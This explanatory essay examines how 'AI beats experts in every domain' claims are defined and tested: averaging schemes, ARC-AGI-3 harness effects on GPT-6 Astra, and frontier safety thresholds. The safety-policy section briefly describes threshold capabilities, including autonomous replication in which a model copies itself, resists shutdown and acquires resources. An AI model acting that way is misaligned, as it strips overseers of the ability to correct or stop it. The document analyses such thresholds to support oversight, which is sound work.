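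Patwardhan and colleagues found that black squares spoiled more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced. They then gave the model general instructions to check its work, including by viewing its files as images. The black squares disappeared, and the model inspected its output this way in 97 percent of runs, up from 15 percent. Its win rate against human professionals rose by 5 percentage points. An evaluator who stopped after the first round would have concluded that GPT-5 couldn't reliably produce a clean PDF, when it only needed better instructions.

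Nobody can test every harness, and the ones evaluators try aren't a random sample. An evaluator can make a more limited claim, for example that a team of five engineers tried for 200 hours and found no harness with which the model beat the experts. If scores were still rising when the team stopped, a better harness probably exists. If scores had leveled off, there is stronger evidence that no harness would let the model beat the experts, but a new idea could still produce one. Companies face the same difficulty when their safety policies require them to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

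Claims of ability also require limits on what a harness can contain. Otherwise, a harness with a chess program inside would make a chess champion of almost any model that could pass on the program's moves. If a developer tries 20 harnesses and reports the best, the evaluator should test that harness again on new tasks, because its score may be partly luck.

The position of "there is a harness" matters as well. For a model m and a harness h, the claim could take either of these forms:

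- One harness for all domains: ∃m ∃h ∀d Beats(m with h, d).
- A harness for each domain: ∃m ∀d ∃h Beats(m with h, d).

The first is a claim about a single system. The second allows a legal harness for law and a laboratory harness for chemistry, so it is a per-domain claim in which all the specialists share a model. As with other specialists, a good enough selector could combine these into one system.

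## What changes when "every domain" becomes an average?

Showing that one system wins in every domain can take thousands of contests, and a single loss refutes the claim. Many researchers therefore combine the results from all domains into one score. The score's meaning depends on how they combine the results.

### Minimum, maximum and mean

A system beats the experts in every domain exactly when its lowest win rate is above 0.50, and in at least one domain exactly when its highest win rate is above 0.50. The minimum can therefore stand in for "every", and the maximum for "some". In the mean, which lies between the two, a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another.

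| | Law | Chemistry | Negotiation | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| System B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| System C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Best system for each domain | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

All three systems average more than 0.50, so each would pass a test based on the mean, although none beats the experts in every domain. It still matters whether a developer must use one system for everything or can choose one for each domain. The best single system, A, averages 0.63, while using the best system for each domain raises the average to 0.80. The two averages would be equal only if one system were best, or tied for best, in all three domains.

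Adding a domain can raise a system's average, but it can never make "every domain" easier to satisfy. If A won 95 percent of its contests in translation, adding translation would lift its average to 0.71, but A would still lose to the chemists. The ranking of A and B also depends on how the domains are weighted. If chemistry counted for 60 percent of the score, law for 30 and negotiation for 10, A's average would fall to 0.57 and B would overtake it with 0.63.

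### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a very broad average in 2007. Their measure of "universal intelligence" covers every environment that a computer program can simulate, where an environment is anything that gives an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about a billionth.

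The weights sum to at most 1, so most environments must have tiny weights. An agent that earned nothing in 1,000 environments of 30 bits each would lose at most about a millionth of a point. It could even fail in infinitely many environments with almost no effect on its score, because a finite number of simple ones have nearly all the weight.

Human professions would hardly count toward an agent's score, because simulating them takes long programs. A program that simulated a lawyer's work, for example, would have to include a language, a body of law and some clients. If each of the 1,016 occupations in the O\*NET database needed a program of at least 1,000 bits, together they could add less than 10⁻²⁹⁸ to the score. In defense of the measure, an agent can do well across so many simple environments only by learning, and the same ability should help it in complex ones. But an agent can still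 score well if that ability doesn't extend to any particular profession.

With an average, it still matters whether the agent is chosen before or after the environment. Suppose one environment gives full reward to an agent that first presses the left button and nothing to one that first presses the right, while another does the reverse. Each environment has an agent that earns full reward in it. But no agent can tell the two environments apart before its first press, so any single agent averages half the full reward across the two.

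Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language, as they do in Solomonoff induction.

### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues chose a much shorter list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups dozens of narrow human abilities into broad ones. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six broad abilities that are physical or sensory. Each of the remaining ten is worth 10 points out of 100.

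The tests are adapted from those that psychologists give to people. For working memory, a system might have to pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order. For long-term memory storage, a user might ask it to summarize the ending of a novel draft they showed it the day before. In one reasoning test, it must use feedback on its attempts to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. In one speed test, it must draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. Different evaluators may therefore give the same system different scores.

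| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing. Both models scored zero on storing new memories.

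The 57 points describe a model from 2025, not the current state of AI. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November, still used the published scores. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), a September review of GPT-6 Astra, noted that nobody had directly tested the model on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

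The definition of AGI requires 100 percent in every ability, so averaging doesn't weaken it. The average matters below 100 percent, where researchers use it to measure progress. It would also matter if a company or a law set a lower pass mark. With a pass mark of 90 percent, a system could pass with no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, compare the result to amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

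Two features of the method limit how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. GPT-5 gets 10 points for mathematics no matter how far it surpasses an educated adult. And as Aguilera Briones points out, an existing theory fixes the list of abilities, so a developer can't drop the weak ones after seeing the results.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to compare each ability with a human sample and report the results as a profile instead of combining them. Their own list of ten abilities includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. They describe one possible system that scores above the human median in all ten and another that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten, so each meets its threshold in every ability, not just on average.

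Even the first is harder to match than it sounds. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but probably still well below half. However, the simplest way to score each ability is to average several tasks, and that average could hide a complete failure at one of them.

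### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary mean rewards specialization. The proposed alternative uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. Lowering p gives the weakest scores more influence. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls toward minus infinity. As p rises toward infinity, it approaches the maximum, so varying p covers the whole range from requiring a high score in "every" domain to requiring one in "some" domain. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has an ordinary mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean (p = −1) of 18. A system that scores 50 in both gets 50 for any p.

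Fourati's "coherence" score is the average of Mₚ over all exponents from −1 to 1. The total of 58 for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total Hendrycks and colleagues now publish.

| Way of averaging | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 |

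GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 is partly an artifact of how zeros are handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score. Using a thousandth instead would roughly double the geometric mean, to about 31, without any change in what the model can do. The coherence score would rise by only about five points.

The method does expose the amnesia that an ordinary mean hides. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero has a mean of 90 but a coherence score of only about 38. Improving the weakest ability also has a large effect. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 percent instead of zero for memory storage. The ordinary mean would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16 to more than 50.

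Fourati also notes, as support, that GPT-5's score of 24 is close to the 18 percent that GPT-5 Pro achieved on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of ARC puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85 percent on those puzzles, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). If that model still had a zero for memory storage, its coherence score could have been at most about 38.

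The main argument against compensation is that abilities depend on one another. A system that can't remember last week's decisions will struggle with a long project, however good its mathematics. Fourati also cites the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. But that correlation describes differences between people, so it doesn't show how badly a machine will perform without one ability, or which exponent to use.

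There are good reasons to let a system's strengths partly offset its weaknesses. If an employer knows how often each kind of task comes up, a mean weighted by those frequencies gives the share of tasks the system will complete, and a weakness at a rare task barely lowers it. Systems can also work around weaknesses. For example, developers make up for a model's missing long-term memory with long context windows, which let it read a large amount of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. An evaluator can check this by testing the system on such tasks, rather than assuming an answer when choosing the formula.

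The minimum also has a statistical drawback, since bad luck in any one domain lowers it. Suppose a system wins 60 percent of its contests in each of ten domains and is tested on 100 contests per domain. The lowest of the ten observed win rates will be about 52 percent on average, even though the system has no weak domain. The mean will usually be within about three points of 60.

No averaging method can fix a test that measures the wrong thing. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a score needs separate evidence for each of three uses: describing past results, measuring an ability and predicting future behavior. In one case it reports, researchers ranked language models with psychological tests designed for people. The ranking didn't match the models' behavior on related tasks, and for sexism and racism it ran in the opposite direction. Balanced scores on human tests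 may therefore not predict balanced performance at work.

### Generality and capability

Another approach separates generality from capability by measuring performance by difficulty instead of by domain. A simple assistant that reliably handles every easy request is general, even though it is not very capable. A program may be capable but lack generality if it solves the hardest problems in one field and nothing elsewhere.

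Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Its *capability*, Ψ, is the area under the curve of ψ. If H is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, with every difficulty level counted equally, then its *spread* is

S = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ)),

and its *generality* is 1/S. The spread is zero, and generality infinite, when the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it.

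Suppose tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 10. The first system solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none above. The second solves 40 percent of tasks at every level, perhaps because it has mastered four domains out of ten and fails completely in the rest. Both have a capability of 4, and both would average 40 percent on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each level. But the first system's spread is 0, while the second's is 4.9. A third system that solved everything up to difficulty 8 would be twice as capable as the first and equally general.

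This measure restores "every" in a limited form, since a perfectly general system solves every task up to its own limit. An evaluator doesn't need to divide the tasks into domains, so a weakness can't disappear inside a broad category.

However, the result depends heavily on how the evaluator measures difficulty. A system that proves hard theorems but fails simple visual puzzles has a large spread on a scale based on human performance, so it looks like a specialist. If the scale is based on the performance of other AI systems instead, the puzzles might count as hard, and the same system would look more general.

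### Can a small shift in the tasks destroy AGI?

Majumdar defines AGI relative to a task distribution, which gives the probability of encountering each task. The definition has nine conditions. The first, breadth, requires that

P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the score that counts as success and δ is the tolerated failure rate. Other conditions require the system to learn from earlier tasks, obey constraints and give reliable estimates of its own chance of success. The breadth condition replaces "every task" with "nearly every task, weighted by how often it comes up".

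Majumdar argues that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution can destroy this property:

1. Suppose there is at least one task that the system fails.
2. Make a new distribution that presents this task with probability η and otherwise draws tasks as before.
3. The system now fails at least a share η of the time, although no set of tasks has become more or less likely by more than η.
4. If η is larger than δ, the system no longer meets the breadth condition.

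Each step is correct, but the conclusion about arbitrarily small shifts doesn't follow. Step 4 requires a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate, or more than 5 percentage points if δ is 5 percent. A shift of size η can't raise the failure rate by more than η, so a system that fails 2 percent of tasks will still satisfy the condition after any shift of up to 3 points. Only a system already at the tolerated failure rate can be pushed above it by an arbitrarily small shift. Small shifts may more easily break the requirement of reliable confidence estimates, because it applies even to confidence levels that the system seldom reports, but Majumdar's proof doesn't use that requirement.

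The argument works fully against a definition that tolerates no failure (δ = 0), because any possible failure then violates the definition, however rarely it occurs under the new distribution. The fragility comes from requiring success at everything, and a small tolerance for failure removes it. Majumdar's proof that universal robustness is impossible has a similar gap, since it counts any failure as a violation even when the condition allows some.

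Majumdar also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task, because one of those distributions puts all the weight on that task. System A's worst task is chemistry, so its lowest average is 0.40. Requiring a good average under every distribution is therefore the same as requiring a good result in every domain.

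Majumdar concludes that no claim of AGI can be independent of the distribution, but the theorem also shows how a claim could hold whatever the weights. If A's win rate in chemistry rose to 0.55, its average across the three domains would be above 0.50 under any weighting. The claim would still depend on which domains were on the list.

Majumdar also cites Rice's theorem to argue that no program can reliably certify AGI. The theorem states that no algorithm can always determine from a program's code whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers programs that may run forever, but when the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, an evaluator can run the system on all of them. If the range of tasks is unlimited, certification may be impossible.

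The sound part of the argument is that the same system can pass under one mix of tasks and fail under another, and mixes may differ greatly in practice. Management tasks make up only 1.4 percent of the examples in the agent tests that Wang and colleagues surveyed. A system that failed all of them and succeeded at everything else would pass 98.6 percent of a test with that mix. At a company where management made up a tenth of the work, the same system would fail 10 percent of the time, twice the 5 percent tolerance.

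## Did the AGI claims of September 2026 meet either definition?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026). He also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified (The Next Web, 2026). This was his personal opinion, and Android Authority noted that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI.

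Neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society pointed out. News reports supplied definitions that they attributed to OpenAI. The Next Web gave OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Fortune (2026) said OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as humans. OpenAI's Charter has "systems" where Fortune has "a system", and "most" where Fortune has "all". The Charter's plural leaves unclear whether one system must do the work alone. Fortune's paraphrase requires a single system and sets a much harder test.

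Brockman's other remarks don't reveal which definition he had in mind. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack". But he was explaining why the company was merging its consumer and business products, so the remark describes an aim, not what Astra can do. He also said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

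In March of that year, Huang had already declared that AGI had been achieved, after the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That question set only one task, and a test with one task can't distinguish the single-system definition from the per-domain definition. In September, Huang named a system but no task. Astra was built with Nvidia's chips, and TechSpot (2026) suggested that he was trying to sell more of them, but his commercial interest doesn't make the claim false.

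### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking evidence for the claims came from ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. To set that baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

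Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a second harness, the provider adapter. Both harnesses ran the same model but gave it different kinds of memory. With the standard harness, only what Astra writes down carries over from one request to the next. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and shortens long conversations by summarizing them, a process called compaction.

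OpenAI had described this effect before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), which examined why its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

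The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role. The same two settings raised Sol's score to only 38.3 percent, and that was on the public games, where Sol had already scored higher than on the semi-private ones. Without those settings, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games, while Sol scored 7.8 percent. However, OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. That comparison credits the model with an improvement that came partly from the harness, although a footnote discloses that OpenAI used its own harness for Astra.

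Both of Astra's scores are real, but they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface. The adapter measures how well a model works with the memory its developer designed for it. The adapter score is more relevant to a claim about a system that people can use, because OpenAI uses these settings in its own products and they contain nothing specific to the games. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. However, ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness too, and it is reasonable to require that a general ability still work when the interface changes.

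Each score describes one system playing every game, so the test measures whether a single system can handle all the games. Its human standard is much lower than in the two strict definitions, because the baseline is the median player who finished the level, not an expert. OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average tester would score only 48 percent on the public games, even though every game had at least one person who could solve it.

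With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. If each level counted as a domain, Astra would still not beat the median player in all of them. The 96 percent and 99.9 percent figures also describe slightly different systems. The first comes from a run at the "max" setting for reasoning effort, which scored 98.6 percent, and the second comes from the lower "high" setting.

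By November, other models had similar scores. The table combines figures from Faisal and from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7%, harness unlabeled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't list the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7 percent, but the model scored 81.2 percent with the standard harness, so the higher score presumably comes from an adapter. ARC Prize also lists 99.1 percent for another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, again without naming the harness. Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, so which model is best at these games depends on the harness.

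A good harness can also compensate for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open Chinese model that ran offline on a single graphics processor. The agent saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and it scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-2, the earlier set of puzzles, scored 87.22 percent with the same base model in a different arrangement, where several agents wrote programs and another revised their answers. Together, the results show that one model can do both tests if a person sets it up for each, so they support a per-domain claim about harnesses.

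### Scores on other tests

Astra's results elsewhere were much less even. These are OpenAI's launch figures, so they describe September's models and not GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2.

| Test | Astra | Best other model in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
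| Agents' Last Exam (using a computer) | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

The percentages are scores on tasks, not win rates against experts. Even Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench would be superhuman if the best professionals scored 30 percent on the same tasks. Its 97.6 percent on FrontierMath does not prove that it beats the best mathematicians. Its work on prime numbers is better evidence that it does. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this limit to 240. Astra helped to reduce it to 186. This clearly improves on what specialists had achieved, although people took part in the work.

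OpenAI reported the highest score Astra achieved at any effort setting, and on one coding test it gave the model extra instructions about writing clean code. The table therefore shows what one model can do when its operator may adjust the settings and instructions for each test, rather than how a single fixed system performs on all of them.

Astra's rank also differed between indexes that average many tests. The research group Epoch AI ranked it first on an index that combines more than 50 tests, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 61 on a different index, level with Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. If the second index were accepted as a measure of general intelligence, Fable 5.1 would have a stronger claim to AGI than Astra.

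### Whose results count as Astra's?

On September 10, a week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed. These included the Turing test, tests for robots, and measures of how long a task an AI can complete alone. The Society concluded that no test is generally accepted.

The Society's most useful point was that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. It concerned a result that OpenAI announced within days of the AGI claims, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions always remain smooth is one of the most famous problems in mathematics. An unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. According to Faisal, when ARC Prize discussed the result in December, it specified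 that the proof was for the forced equations, which include an outside force acting on the fluid.

Under the single-system definition, the verification counts as evidence for Astra, but the discovery does not. Under the per-domain definition, the discovery counts fully as evidence about mathematics, as long as the definition includes unreleased systems. The Society's table is less strict, because it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test. Astra can probably do what its predecessors did, but this is an assumption rather than a test result.

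The comparison also includes ten tasks that the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed as part of a bet about AI at the end of 2027. Marcus cited them in his reply to Huang. The tasks differ substantially from one another, and completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The Society's wording leaves open whether one system must complete all eight. Suppose two systems each complete five tasks, and two of those tasks are the same. Together they complete eight, but neither does so alone. The single-system reading makes more sense for a test of generality.

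Either way, the threshold is a version of "most", since it allows two failures. If the ten tasks were a random sample of some larger set, eight successes would show with 95 percent confidence that the system can do at least about 49 percent of the set. But Marcus and Brundage didn't choose their tasks at random, and a system that could do eight deliberately difficult tasks could probably do many easier ones.

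In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks require something closer to superintelligence. Forrester also accuses Marcus of changing the standard, because he had earlier helped develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published. The objection about difficulty is fair if AGI means the ability of a typical adult. But the earlier definition wouldn't have supported Huang's claim either, because it requires a full score in every ability and nobody had published such a result for Astra.

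### The claims under three readings

Nobody showed that Astra met the single-system definition. It would have had to beat the experts in every domain with one fixed configuration. The published results cover few domains, mostly without comparing Astra with experts. If the domains include physical trades such as plumbing, the claim that Astra met the definition is false, because Astra is software and its launch involved no robot that could do such work.

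If the list includes only work on a computer, the claim is unproven and probably false. AutomationBench is a good place to look for a counterexample. One result would be enough to refute the claim if professionals with the same tools and time reliably scored above 41.4 percent and the two sides had agreed to count this kind of work as a domain. AI researcher Toby Walsh made a related criticism, telling the Australian Computer Society that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system reasons and adapts in unfamiliar situations, which is only one part of human intelligence.

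The per-domain definition allows much more evidence. Claude Fable 5.1 can answer the academic questions, OpenAI's unreleased model can look for proofs, and specialist programs can play games such as chess and Go. This makes the case for mathematics very strong. Adding other systems doesn't help where Astra already had the best score, as it did on AutomationBench among the models OpenAI listed. Unless a specialist or an unreleased model does better there, the same comparison with professionals could refute the AGI claim under both definitions. Physical work probably refutes the per-domain claim as well, since that claim would require a robot that outperforms the best plumbers, another that outperforms the best surgeons, and so on.

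Brockman and Huang didn't say that AI surpasses the experts in every domain, so it is fairer to judge their claim by a weaker standard, such as the Charter's "most economically valuable work". The most relevant test of that standard is GDPval, OpenAI's own comparison of AI with human professionals, but the company reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The claim therefore lacks its most relevant evidence, though this doesn't mean Astra would have scored badly. Even a high score would cover only occupations that are mainly digital.

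The AGI claims are strongest under a standard like Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI", which requires matching the median skilled adult. Forrester's title seems to refer to this level. Astra outperformed the median player on 96 percent of levels in games it had to learn as it played, which is the right kind of evidence for this standard. ARC Prize called the model a step change, and François Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine. However, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Astra may well have matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, but showing this would require comparisons with working adults on many more kinds of task than OpenAI published.

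## Which definition do safety thresholds use, and does it matter?

OpenAI placed stricter safeguards on Astra because of its skill at hacking, without having to decide whether the model was AGI. On September 1, 2026, two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical", the company's highest capability level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

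OpenAI made this decision under its frontier safety policy, a published set of rules on which safeguards a developer must have in place when a model reaches a given threshold. The idea dates from 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have adopted such a policy.

### One model, one dangerous capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, each with a High and a Critical threshold. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The thresholds are meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

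| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | helps novices create known threats | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering with tools and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of important flaws | with tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
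| AI self-improvement | has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | fully automates AI research |

Let m be a model and c a dangerous capability, and let Reaches(m, c) mean that m reaches the threshold for c. OpenAI has to act if

∃m ∃c Reaches(m, c).

OpenAI's rule uses "there is" for both the system and the domain, so swapping their order doesn't change its meaning. The rule therefore avoids the ambiguity in "AI surpasses human experts in every domain", and OpenAI can apply it without defining AGI.

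The condition is also weaker than either strict definition. If every domain had a system that outperformed its experts, one of those systems would outperform the experts in computer security and would presumably reach the cybersecurity threshold. But a model can reach that threshold and still do worse than lawyers, chemists and negotiators in their own fields.

For biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High level if it can help novices do what they couldn't do with the tools available in 2021. A model that knows less than every professional biologist could qualify, because the danger comes from the larger number of people who could succeed. At the Critical level, the model can still be a helper, though the person it helps may be an expert. Only the thresholds that exclude human help require the model to supply every necessary skill itself.

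A model also meets a safety threshold if just one harness brings out the capability. OpenAI tests for the full capability that an attacker could extract, using the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It treats each result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better harness.

Version 2 of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) promised a revision to bring together safeguards across training and deployment.

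Google's policy has a similar structure. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for machine-learning research. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked" levels in some of these domains. These levels trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the levels to one model, risk by risk.

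Anthropic's policy has moved furthest from fixed thresholds. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the original version matched levels of capability with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, with notes on the old levels in an appendix.

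The February version named four concerns: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, opportunities for serious sabotage, and automated research in important fields. Any one of these is enough to require attention, as in the other two policies. However, Anthropic wrote "AI systems" in the plural, which could allow several systems to reach a threshold together.

### Thresholds that depend on broader ability

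Automating AI research is the main exception to the pattern of narrow capabilities. It is a single domain, but it includes programming, mathematics, designing experiments, choosing problems and explaining results to colleagues. A system that can do all of this might also build specialized systems for other domains, as the development service does in Drexler's model.

OpenAI gives two ways to reach its Critical threshold in this area. The first is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which describes a single system. The second is an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, at a pace that is sustainable for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

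The second test depends on the speed of research, so a group of narrow agents could trigger it. One might write code, another find faulty training data and a third monitor experiments, though none could do a scientist's whole job. The wording still refers to "the model" as the cause, but OpenAI would find it hard to separate one model's contribution from that of the other tools its researchers use.

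The High threshold for AI research refers to an assistant for every OpenAI researcher, but it only requires the model to have an *equivalent* impact, which makes the condition more like an average. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and the model gives 50 of them twice the benefit of such an assistant and the other 50 nothing. The total benefit is the same as if all 100 had the assistant.

Google's September 2025 version had a level for models that could fully automate the work of "any team" of AI researchers at Google, at a comparable cost. "Any" can mean "every" or "at least one". Under the first meaning, with t for a team, the condition is

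∃m ∀t Automates(m, t),

which is the single-system definition with research teams in place of domains. If Google had 50 such teams, a model that could replace 49 of them would fall short. Under the second meaning, replacing one team would be enough. The first is the more natural reading after "can", but it would delay the trigger until the model had mastered the most difficult team's work. A separate level in that version concerned a large acceleration of AI progress, which could be reached much earlier.

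Another kind of threshold also follows the single-system definition, because it requires one model to have several abilities. OpenAI describes "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. This list of abilities is short, and the threshold doesn't compare the model with experts. OpenAI lists it as a research category rather than a tracked one, so a model with all these abilities would not automatically need particular safeguards. OpenAI's planned response is to make the category a tracked one.

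On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed thresholds for general ability itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

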